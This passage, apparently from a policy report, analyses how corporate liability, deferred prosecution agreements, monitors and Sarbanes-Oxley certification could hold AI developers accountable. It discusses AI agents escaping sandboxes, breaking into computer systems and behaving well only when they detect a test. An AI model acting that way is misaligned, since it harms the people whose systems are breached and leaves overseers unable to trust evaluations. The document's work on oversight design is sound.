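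People with the right incentives can still act only on what they know. An engineer may notice an agent testing the limits of its sandbox without knowing that a release is two weeks away, while the executive who set the date never hears about the agent's behaviour. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) relates this to what business ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible for it.

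### What a company can do that a court cannot

The opposite view is that companies are well placed to discipline their own staff, and will do so if the law makes the companies pay. Arlen and Kraakman accept that in an ideal world the law could make every wrongdoer pay for the harm, but in practice most employees have too little money, and the state finds it expensive to work out who was at fault. The employer can often identify the wrongdoers more cheaply. It can also change the conditions that led to the misconduct, by screening new staff, requiring several people to agree on a risky decision or tying pay to long-run results.

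For measures like these, they prefer strict liability for the company. A court would struggle to tell a good bonus scheme from a dangerous one, because a scheme that rewards good work often rewards profitable misconduct too. Under strict liability, the court can leave the company to redesign its bonuses.

According to Arlen and Kraakman, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that when an employer is already liable, the state should also punish employees if the employer's own power to punish them is too limited. In the example above, dismissal might cost the manager $1 million, far short of the $4 million needed. A court could add a fine or, if she could not pay it, a prison sentence.

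Polinsky and Shavell would hold the company strictly liable for accidents but punish an employee only for carelessness. Applied to AI, this would make a developer pay whenever its agents caused damage, while an engineer who had built a sensible sandbox would not be punished. But lawyers for the company and the engineer would then argue over what counts as a sensible sandbox, which is the question strict liability was supposed to avoid.

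### Why a liable company may look less closely

A serious flaw of strict liability is that it can discourage companies from monitoring their staff. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) describes this problem. Closer monitoring prevents some misconduct, but it also produces evidence of the misconduct it fails to prevent. If that evidence adds more liability than prevention removes, a company saves money by not monitoring.

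Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company whose employees commit five offences without monitoring and three with it. Monitoring also raises the chance that the authorities detect each offence, from 20 to 50 per cent. The table adds the assumptions that each offence does $10 million of harm and that monitoring costs $5 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
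|---|---|---|
| Offences | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of detecting each offence | 20% | 50% |
| Harm to others | 50 | 30 |
| Harm plus cost of monitoring | 50 | 35 |
| Company's expected cost if the fine is always 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Company's expected cost if the fine is 50 without monitoring and 20 with it | 50 | 35 |

Monitoring is worthwhile for society, but with a fixed fine of 20, the company does better without it. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive to the company. At 100, the company expects to pay 100 if it doesn't monitor and 155 if it does.

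The solution is to charge companies less if they monitor and report what they find. Arlen and Kraakman would still make those companies pay for the harm, because a company that paid only the 5 for monitoring would ignore the remaining 30 of harm and do too much of whatever caused it. They would charge such a company the harm divided by the chance of detection, here 20, and charge much more to a company that doesn't monitor. The scheme therefore depends as much on a severe standard penalty as on a generous discount.

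US sentencing guidelines have offered companies discounts of this sort since 1991, and prosecutors sometimes suspend charges against a company that reforms and reports. Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines gave too little incentive to monitor and report. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties can also discourage professional firms from monitoring. This challenges the common belief that the threat of going out of business strongly motivates a firm to prevent misconduct.

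AI companies face the same temptation to keep fewer records. California's attorney general says OpenAI's own officials provided the figure of more than 80 incidents in the state's lawsuit. A developer with fewer records would have had less to tell him. Similarly, the securities firm Princeton Newport recorded its traders' phone calls, and the government later used the recordings as evidence against it.

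The temptation is weaker when the developer can fix what it finds. If monitoring in the example had reduced the offences from five to one, the expected fines would have fallen by half, and the company would have monitored as long as this cost less than it saved. A developer that knows how to correct a fault can correct it in every copy of the model, which no employer can do with its staff. But outsiders most need to know about misaligned behaviour that nobody knows how to train away, and a developer that discovers such behaviour has mostly produced evidence that a plaintiff can use against it.

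A discount for monitoring also requires someone to judge whether the monitoring was adequate. A court can easily check that a developer kept logs of what its agents did, but not whether anyone competent read them. Arlen and Kraakman answer that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, while strict liability alone may produce none.

### What studies of corporate crime found

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, tried to combine everything researchers had measured about laws, punishments and inspections aimed at companies. They found 265 eligible studies, but many did not report enough detail to calculate an effect. According to the abstract, the summary includes 106 studies and the overall quality of evidence is low.

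The table gives average effects on offending by companies, from studies that compared companies or periods without following changes over time. A positive number means less crime. Effects from studies that compared two groups are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The other effects are correlations, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the measure did nothing.

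| Measure | Comparisons of two groups | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 0.021 (5 results, *p* = 0.054) | Too few results |
| Punishments, such as fines and prosecutions | 0.204 (5 results, *p* = 0.758) | 0.083 (10 results, *p* = 0.110) |
| Regulation, such as inspections | 0.871 (8 results, *p* < 0.001) | −0.061 (18 results, *p* = 0.310) |
| Several measures combined | Too few results | 0.114 (6 results, *p* = 0.029) |

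The figure of 0.204 for punishments is especially fragile because it averages an effect of 2.04, from a US Environmental Protection Agency report on its own enforcement, with four negative results. The negative results don't mean that fines cause crime, because authorities punish the worst offenders most, which can make punishment look useless or harmful in a simple comparison even when it works.

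Inspections show a large average effect on companies (0.871) but little or no effect in the other column, and according to the abstract, the effect on companies is not significant. Combined measures were the most consistent, with five of six results positive, but their average effect is small. Across the review, only 4 of 25 average effects were statistically significant, and studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence.

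In *What Works?*, a follow-up using 80 effects from 58 studies, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) again found that combined measures reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Regulation was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, though not in every type of study. They recommend regular inspections that also teach companies how to comply. In a commentary, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) praised their care but saw limits in the studies behind most of the tests.

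These studies do not settle whether large damages would make AI developers careful, because few of them concern private lawsuits. The results fit Coffee's calculation, in which a higher chance of detection can replace an impossibly large fine. They also give little support to the idea that higher penalties alone would be enough.

### Bankers with their own money at risk

Buell (2017) writes in *Criminally Bad Management* that civil liability and pay schemes have only limited effects on managers, which is one reason people turn to criminal law. The best evidence on personal liability, though, is about financial liability.

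In nineteenth-century New England, a banker could lose personal wealth when his bank got into trouble. New laws separated a wife's property from her husband's, so his creditors could no longer take it. Bankers who married after such a law had less to lose than those who had married before it. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks run by the two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had more protection borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it less likely that differences in age or temperament explain the results.

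This is good evidence that personal exposure changes how people run a company, but it may apply less to AI. The manager of a small bank could judge most of its loans himself, and a bad loan eventually showed up as a loss in the accounts. An AI executive relies on hundreds of specialists, and the worst accidents may be ones that have never happened before.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime is a modern version. Since 2016 it has required banks to state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. When a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban her if they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before the regime began.

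One case under these rules involved something fairly similar to an AI release. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. Nobody has shown that cases like this make banks more careful. Most senior managers who answered a regulator's survey in 2020 said the regime had improved behaviour, but they may have answered favourably because a regulator was asking.

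### Taking back pay

A clawback lets a company recover pay after something goes wrong. Since 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to recover bonuses from executives if they correct their accounts and the bonuses turn out to have been too high, even if the executives weren't at fault. A chatbot that harms users, or an agent that breaks into another company, would not trigger this rule unless the accounts were also wrong.

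Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks had to correct their accounts less often. In a second study in 2015, they found that managers at these companies had partly switched to other ways of improving reported profits, such as cutting research spending. A clawback that depended on reported AI incidents could fail in the same way, because executives could protect their pay by having fewer incidents reported. It would work better if it depended on something executives couldn't easily influence, such as an outside evaluator's findings.

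Clawbacks can at least involve large sums. Wells Fargo took back $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. But the bank had already dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice, most of them junior, before it penalized the people who set the targets.

### Executives who did not know

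American courts sometimes go further and convict executives of violations they neither committed nor knew about. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors only have to show that the executive's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. He can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent it. The doctrine mainly covers food, drugs and some environmental offences.

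In the leading case, in 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Inspectors had warned him about the problem, but he had left the cleaning to subordinates. He was fined $250. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg producer whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

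Because the doctrine makes an executive liable for what she could have prevented, she gains nothing by telling her staff not to send her bad news. It therefore partly answers Arlen's paradox, at least for the person at the top. However, while a food company knows how to keep rats out of a warehouse, an AI company can't yet guarantee that an agent will stay in its sandbox. If prison depends on an outcome that nobody can reliably prevent, cautious people will refuse the job, and it may go to someone who underestimates the danger.

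### Who really pays, and who takes the blame

Executives who are held personally liable often don't bear the cost themselves, because companies commonly promise to cover their legal costs and buy insurance for directors and officers. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. The UK's financial regulator prohibits firms from paying the fines it imposes on their managers or insuring against them, and a personal penalty for AI executives would probably need the same rule. Arlen and Kraakman add that employees who may be liable for accidents will demand higher wages, so part of the cost returns to the company even without an indemnity.

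Executives can also respond defensively, like the doctors who ordered more tests when patients could sue them. An AI executive might even delay a useful model, since a delay carries no risk of prison. Some extra caution may be welcome at companies racing one another, but less so if it consists of paperwork that keeps staff from studying the model.

Scapegoating is the other danger. A company can appoint a head of safety, give her no power to stop a release and let her take the blame when something goes wrong. Prosecutors may accept this because her name is already in the documents.

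### Who decides at an AI developer

Some developers have said in writing who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a named Responsible Scaling Officer. So the problem of many hands is smaller for releases than for most things a large company does. A law could require every frontier developer to state in writing who makes this decision, much as US law makes chief executives sign their companies' financial reports.

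Krook argues that AI agents create a gap in criminal law, because neither the developer nor the user can fully predict or control what an agent does. He proposes strict liability offences and corporate governance duties for developers when the public is at risk. But an executive can be at fault without predicting the particular act. If a model sometimes escapes from its sandbox in tests, an executive who releases it anyway has taken a known risk, even if they couldn't predict which computer it would break into.

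It seems fair to hold someone personally responsible only if she had the authority to stop what happened, good reason to know about the danger and the means to deal with it. A chief executive who overrules a written warning from the advisory group meets all three conditions. One who relies on thorough evaluations that turn out to be wrong does not, although the company might still have to pay. A safety lead who objected and was overruled should not be punished for the decision, and her objection is evidence against whoever overruled her. If an engineer misconfigured a test environment by mistake, the company should handle it through its own discipline, because retraining him or adding a second reviewer costs far less than a trial.

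Making an executive sign for each release isn't enough. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, before any release decision. The person who approved the test may have been several levels below the chief executive, with no control over the security budget. A rule modelled on the UK regime would also have to make a senior manager responsible for internal testing and give her the authority to stop it. The criminal clauses in Hawley and Murphy's bill, as news reports describe them, don't specify who inside the company would answer for such a test.

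## Deferred prosecution agreements

Prosecutors can also use a criminal charge to change how managers run a company, without convicting anyone. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they charge the company, then suspend the case while the company pays, reforms and reports to them. If the company keeps its promises, they drop the charge.

### How an agreement works

In the United States, a case usually goes through these steps:

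1. Prosecutors investigate, sometimes because the company has reported itself.
2. They file a charge in court together with the agreement that suspends it.
3. The company admits to a written statement of facts. Prosecutors can use this against it later, so a conviction is very likely if the deal collapses.
4. The company pays a penalty, and sometimes compensation.
5. It reforms its compliance programme, the internal system for preventing and catching crimes.
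6. In some cases it must also hire an outside monitor, who checks the reforms and reports to the prosecutors.
7. When the term ends, the prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge. If they decide that the company has broken the agreement, they can take it to trial.

A non-prosecution agreement contains similar promises, but prosecutors normally file no charge, so no judge is involved. This makes little difference in practice, because American judges almost never reject a deferred prosecution agreement. In the UK, a judge must approve a deferred prosecution agreement twice, first in outline and then in final form, and must find that it is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. UK law also limits these agreements to a list of mostly economic crimes, such as bribery and fraud. Hacking is not on the list, so British prosecutors could not offer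 a developer an agreement if its AI agent hacked into a computer system.

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, studied 193 agreements of both kinds that listed companies signed with the US Justice Department between 2001 and 2019, using a registry of corporate prosecutions that the law professor Brandon Garrett helped build. The average term was 30 months. The median penalty was $17 million, though some very large penalties raised the mean to $95 million. About 82 per cent of the agreements required a better compliance programme and half required changes to the board, but only 31 per cent required a monitor.

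Penalties under these agreements tend to be low. Haugh and McCartney (2024), in *DPA Discounts*, found that penalties in foreign bribery cases were consistently below the bottom of the range in the sentencing guidelines. A discount makes sense if it rewards companies for monitoring themselves and reporting what they find, as Arlen and Kraakman proposed, but it weakens deterrence if companies expect it whatever they do.

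### Whether a conviction destroys a company

Defenders of these deals usually point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Its staff shredded Enron documents as regulators were starting to investigate. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, it chose to go to trial, and a jury convicted it of obstruction of justice in June. Its clients left and it collapsed. Thousands of people lost their jobs, and most of them had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save those jobs.

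Andersen is a poor guide to how other companies fare after a conviction, though. An auditor depends on its reputation for honesty, and the scandal and the charge had driven away many of Andersen's clients before the verdict. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) cites a study by Gabriel Markoff that found no listed company that a conviction had put out of business between 2001 and 2010.

Markoff's result weakens the claim that a conviction generally destroys a company, but it doesn't prove that prosecutors could safely convict any company. They may have offered deals to the companies most likely to collapse, such as banks that would lose a licence, and convicted the sturdier ones.

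A large AI developer is probably somewhere in between. Its business customers can switch to a rival's model quickly, much as Andersen's clients found other auditors. But they buy the model for what it can do, such as writing code, and a conviction for lying to a regulator wouldn't change that. The greater danger might be losing government contracts.

Investors seem to find settlements reassuring. Kolaric, Flore and Schiereck (2017), in *Settlement agreement types of federal corporate prosecution in the U.S*, found that shareholders gained on average when companies settled criminal cases. This may only mean that the settlements cost less than investors had feared, since share prices may already have fallen by much more when the investigations became public.

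### Companies that offend again

In October 2021 the US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said in *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* that 10 to 20 per cent of recent significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. She asked whether some companies had come to treat the fines as a cost of doing business. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* concludes from the record of repeat offenders that the agreements do not work.

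Repeat offences alone can't show whether deferred prosecution agreements reduce reoffending. Monaco's figure is a share of settlements, so it doesn't give the share of companies that offend again. Suppose 15 of every 100 companies that signed a deal committed another crime. If 30 would have done so after a conviction, the deals halved reoffending, but if only 10 would have, the deals increased it. A bank with 200,000 employees also has more opportunities to break the law than a small manufacturer, and prosecutors who already know a company may be quicker to notice its next offence.

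For years, the Justice Department did not try to find out whether deferred prosecution agreements helped to combat corporate crime. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the department had no measure of this. The department responded with an annual report, first submitted in December 2010, on how many agreements had ended successfully, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. That number doesn't show whether the agreements helped to combat crime, since an agreement can end successfully because prosecutors are easily satisfied.

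Shirley made a better comparison, between listed companies that signed agreements and those that pleaded guilty. She followed each company before and after its first settlement, using data from 2003 to 2018. After signing agreements, companies were less likely to face another federal prosecution or action from the financial regulator over their accounts. She found no such improvement after guilty pleas. But the companies that signed agreements became more likely to break federal, state and local regulations.

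These results are hard to interpret. The agreements may have stopped serious crimes without making companies more careful about ordinary rules. Alternatively, prosecutors may have been reluctant to charge a company they had just declared reformed, while other regulators watched it more closely. Shirley describes her results as associations. She warns that prosecutors don't publish why they choose a deal or a guilty plea, so the two groups of companies may have differed from the start.

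Garrett found in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors had charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases in which companies signed agreements between 2001 and 2014.

### What monitors achieve

The clearest evidence concerns monitors. Gallo and colleagues compared the 59 agreements that required a monitor with the 134 that did not. While the monitor was on site, companies committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than similar companies without one. The average company had 46 violations over the whole period, so this is roughly 8 to 12 fewer. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

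Prosecutors impose monitors on companies with more serious offences, which could distort the comparison. However, companies with and without monitors were similar in size and profitability, and their violations had not differed significantly before the agreements. Politics also influenced which companies got a monitor. The first Trump administration cut back on monitors, and Monaco reversed that policy in 2021. Gallo and colleagues checked whether regulators had been more lenient with monitored companies, and found no drop in environmental inspections.

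They then tried to measure whether the monitors had changed how executives thought, by analysing what executives said about ethics and compliance in the unscripted part of calls with investors. These remarks improved while the monitor was there, but the improvement faded afterwards. It lasted longer when the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer.

Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor directly costs a company about 2 per cent of its net income. They also found a lasting drop in innovation, measured by patents. For AI, the effect of such a drop would depend largely on which projects the company gave up. Many people would welcome slower releases of risky agents, but the agreement would have done harm if the company abandoned difficult safety research because the monitor preferred established procedures.

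### Boeing

Boeing had already had a monitor when Ford and Hess (2009) wrote about the practice. Its best-known agreement came later, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to the plane's flight-control software.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the aviation regulator about the software. It filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The agreement did not require an independent monitor.

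Prosecutors had not consulted the families. In February 2023, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that this had violated the families' rights, but that he had no power to change the deal. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, agreed that judges can't review the substance of such agreements and held that the families' challenge was premature.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to its *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing disputed this, but the agreement let the government alone decide whether there had been a breach, so no court tested the finding. The finding concerned Boeing's fraud controls,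 not how it attached panels to its planes.

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept a monitor. O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 the department, now under the Trump administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including fines, compensation and safety improvements, and would pick its own compliance consultant. The department said the families of 110 victims either supported a settlement before trial or did not oppose this one, according to Fortune (2025).

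Because a charge was pending, the department needed O'Connor's permission to drop it. He gave permission on 6 November 2025 in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, but he criticised almost everything about the deal. He agreed with the families that it failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. However, precedent let him refuse only if the prosecutors had acted in bad faith, and he found they had not.

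The families appealed again and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that the court had told them in 2023 that they were too early and now told them that they were too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

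Boeing's leaders also avoided personal liability in these cases. Prosecutors charged only one person, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him after he argued that he was a scapegoat for the company's wider failures. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the safety problems behind the panel accident (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

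The Boeing case shows how weak the threat of prosecution behind an agreement can become, though nobody can say whether convicting the company in 2021 would have prevented the panel accident. Grenadier and Grenadier, in *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, point out that signing an agreement gives a company a valuable option to breach it. Suppose the promised reforms cost $200 million, and a company that skips them has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay another $300 million. Skipping them costs $150 million on average, which is $50 million less than carrying them out. Prosecutors can remove this incentive by checking more often or by making the second penalty much harsher. In Boeing's case they declared a breach, which cost the company money, and then settled for an agreement without a conviction or a monitor.

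### Which crimes could lead to an agreement with an AI developer

President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if AI models get out of hand, Eastland reports. Prosecutors would first need a crime to charge. Hacking is the obvious candidate after the Hugging Face breach, but under current law prosecutors would have to prove intent. Hawley and Murphy's bill would make it easier to charge the company.

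Boeing's case suggests another route. Prosecutors charged the company with deceiving its regulator rather than causing the crashes, so they didn't have to prove that anyone meant a plane to go down. It is a federal crime to lie to a government agency about something that matters to its work, and US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what a single employee does on the job. If a developer's staff told the White House task force that an agent had never left its sandbox, despite having logs that showed it had, prosecutors could charge the company without deciding what the agent intended.

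False safety claims could also amount to fraud. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October over its safety claims brought civil cases, which are easier to prove. In a criminal case, prosecutors would need evidence that employees knew such claims were false and used them to get money from customers or investors.

This route would leave a large gap. A developer that honestly told the government about a dangerous test, then carried it out carelessly, might have committed no crime. A developer with no duty to report could stay within the law by saying very little.

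### What the agreement could require

An agreement should commit the developer to things that it controls and that an outsider can check, such as the examples in the table. It can't sensibly require the developer to make its models aligned, because nobody knows how to guarantee that. Requiring an "effective safety programme" wouldn't help much either, because the two sides could argue for years over what the phrase means.

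| Promise | What the monitor would need to see | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents only in a sandbox that a separate team has tried to break | The team's reports, network records, and the results of the monitor's own attempts | The team tries only the escape routes it already knows |
| Report every escape to prosecutors within three days | Complete logs of internal tests, and staff messages about them | The logs exist but nobody reads them |
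| Give a named executive the power to stop a test or release | Written objections and the decisions that followed | Staff learn to object only in conversation |
| Fix serious misbehaviour before the next release | Training records, and results on tests the developer has never seen | The model behaves well only when it detects a test |

The monitor would need access to models that the developer uses only internally, since the Hugging Face breach came from an internal test. She would also need to look at the training data and run new tests herself. Otherwise, if an agent stopped breaking into websites, she couldn't tell whether the developer had corrected the behaviour or just trained the agent to pass a particular test. She would also need to speak to engineers without their managers in the room.

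The monitor would also have to understand the developer's technical work. Monitors are often former prosecutors, and Gallo and colleagues note that they may not know enough about the company to improve how it works. A former prosecutor could establish whether an executive had ignored a written warning, but would need machine learning researchers to judge whether the warning was sound. These researchers could have the same ties to developers that expert witnesses have, so prosecutors should choose the team and check its members' shareholdings. Some developers already let outside evaluators work inside the company, but a monitor would report to prosecutors who can revive a criminal charge.

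Monitors' reports rarely become public, because companies want to protect trade secrets. An AI developer would have a good case for keeping its training methods private, but a much weaker one for hiding how often its agents escaped. The agreement could require a public summary of how many incidents occurred, how serious they were and whether the developer met its deadlines. Customers and insurers could then use the findings too.

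A typical term of 30 months would outlast several generations of models, so the promises should cover how the developer tests and releases any model, not only the one that led to the charge. But if AI companies behave like those Gallo and colleagues studied, they will return to their old habits when the monitor leaves. Prosecutors could keep the monitor in place until the company passes a series of surprise tests, instead of setting an end date. They can't keep a charge pending forever, though, so if the company's agents need permanent supervision, a regulator should provide it.

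## Executive certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires named executives to certify their company's accounts and its internal controls, the procedures that prevent and catch errors and misconduct. It applies to companies with publicly traded shares in the US, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing, whereas a deferred prosecution agreement binds a single company, and only after prosecutors have built a case against it. Congress passed the Act after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, where senior executives said they had not known what was happening below them.

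### What the executives sign

Section 302 of the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, which they must have designed so that important information from lower down reaches the two officers, and must have evaluated within the 90 days before the report. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or employees with a significant role in them.

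Section 906 adds criminal penalties for executives who certify a report knowing that it breaks the rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the maximum is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the executive acts wilfully. Prosecutors have to prove in both cases that the executive knew the report broke the rules.

Section 404 deals only with a company's controls over financial reporting. Each year management must assess whether they work, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, points out that the act did not order companies to change their controls. A 1977 law already required adequate controls. Section 404 makes companies disclose weaknesses and relies on investors and the risk of lawsuits to get them fixed.

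### From the accounts department to the chief executive

Suppose a software company makes a $12 million sale in the last week of a quarter. In a separate email, the salesman has promised that the customer can cancel within 90 days, so the company shouldn't count the money as revenue yet. The sale reaches the chief executive like this:

1. A junior accountant enters the sale. One of the company's controls requires her to get the signed contract and a written statement from the salesman that he made no other promises.
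2. Her manager checks the entry against the contract and approves it.
3. The division's head of finance signs a statement that the division's figures are correct. The act doesn't require these internal certificates, but many companies use them.
4. A committee of lawyers and accountants collects the problems from every division and decides what the report should mention.
5. The chief financial officer and chief executive question the committee, review the report and sign.
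6. After the end of the year, the outside auditor reports on whether the controls worked, having tested a sample of sales.

If the salesman lies to the accountant, the chief executive signs a false report but commits no crime, because he doesn't know it is false. If the accountant finds the email and the chief financial officer tells her to enter the sale anyway, he certifies a report he knows is false and could go to prison. If nobody at the company asks salesmen about side promises, the control is weak, and management may have to report the weakness under section 404 even if this quarter's figures are right.

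Subordinates' certificates matter mainly because they leave a record. A chief executive who has received a written warning can't easily plead ignorance later. Section 302 also makes deliberate ignorance riskier, because it requires chief executives to certify that they have set up a system for reporting problems to them.

### Whether the accounts became more honest

Investors learned little from the first executive certifications. In June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, ordered the top executives of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by 14 August. If investors had learned anything new from the certifications, share prices should have risen when executives signed and fallen at companies that missed the deadline. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya,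 Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found neither reaction. Haslem said the market had "already sorted out which were good or bad" (FSU, 2007). The study only tests whether a signature helps investors tell honest companies from dishonest ones. Executives might still prepare the next report more carefully because they will have to sign it.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for manipulation in the accounts of 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. A company's profit includes income it has earned but not yet received and costs it has not yet paid. Accountants call these adjustments accruals, and an executive can inflate profit by, for example, assuming that more customers will pay their bills than really will. For each industry and year, the researchers estimated the usual relationship

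*T*/*A* = *k*₁(1/*A*) + *k*₂(Δ*R*/*A*) + *k*₃(*P*/*A*) + *ε*,

where *T* is the company's accruals, *A* its total assets a year earlier, Δ*R* the growth in its revenue and *P* the value of its property and equipment. They used this to predict each company's normal accruals, after removing sales that customers had not yet paid for from revenue growth. They treated the gap between actual and predicted accruals as a sign of manipulation. It is a rough measure. When they examined 12 companies with very large gaps, more than half had big write-downs or restructuring costs, which can be perfectly honest.

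The gaps grew until the scandals and shrank after 2002, but manipulation of the business itself seemed to increase. Instead of adjusting the books, companies could offer discounts to bring sales forward, cut research and advertising, or overproduce so that fixed costs were spread over more units and each one looked cheaper. In a survey the paper cites, 80 per cent of the executives said they would cut spending on things like research and advertising to meet an earnings target. Such cuts may hurt the company, but the accounts still record them accurately, so the chief executive can sign honestly.

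Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the act or the publicity around the scandals caused the change. A later study, *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, disputes that executives shifted from one kind of manipulation to the other. It finds that both kinds fell at first, and that manipulation of accruals later returned to its old level while manipulation of business operations stayed lower. The improvement in accounting may therefore have been temporary, and nobody has settled whether the shift happened.

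The best causal evidence comes from an exemption that let companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares delay complying with section 404. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies on either side of that threshold and found that those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously. According to Coates and Srinivasan, the complying companies' audit fees also rose by 86 per cent, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million, which is roughly 0.4 per cent of its value in a year. Iliev concluded that compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

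We can't infer much from these results about large companies, for which the cost is a smaller share of their value. Costs also fell as companies and auditors gained experience, and after regulators in 2007 let auditors concentrate on the most important risks. Some companies took steps to keep their market value below the $75 million threshold. Lawmakers who apply AI rules only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power should expect similar behaviour from companies near the threshold.

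Coates and Srinivasan find signs of better accounting across many studies, but weak evidence that the act caused the improvement, because it affected nearly all large companies at once and left few to compare them with. Auditors uncovered 24 per cent of corporate frauds after the act, compared with 6 per cent before. This suggests that outside checks produced at least some of the improvement that people often credit to executives' signatures.

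### Companies that admit weak controls

The share of companies whose auditors judged their controls ineffective fell from 16.9 per cent in 2005 to 2.4 per cent in 2010. Controls may have improved, but companies and auditors may also have become less willing to report problems.

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts and turned out to have had weak internal controls all along. Only 32.4 per cent had reported the weakness at the time, and the share was falling. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were larger, needed to raise money, or paid their auditors more for services other than auditing. Companies with new managers or auditors were more likely to report one, perhaps because newcomers don't have to admit to their own mistakes.

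With Biyu Wu, they then asked what happened to the companies that had been honest. They compared 134 companies that had disclosed weak controls before correcting their accounts with 525 that had not. The honest ones fared worse, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*:

| Consequence after the correction | How much likelier for companies that had disclosed weak controls |
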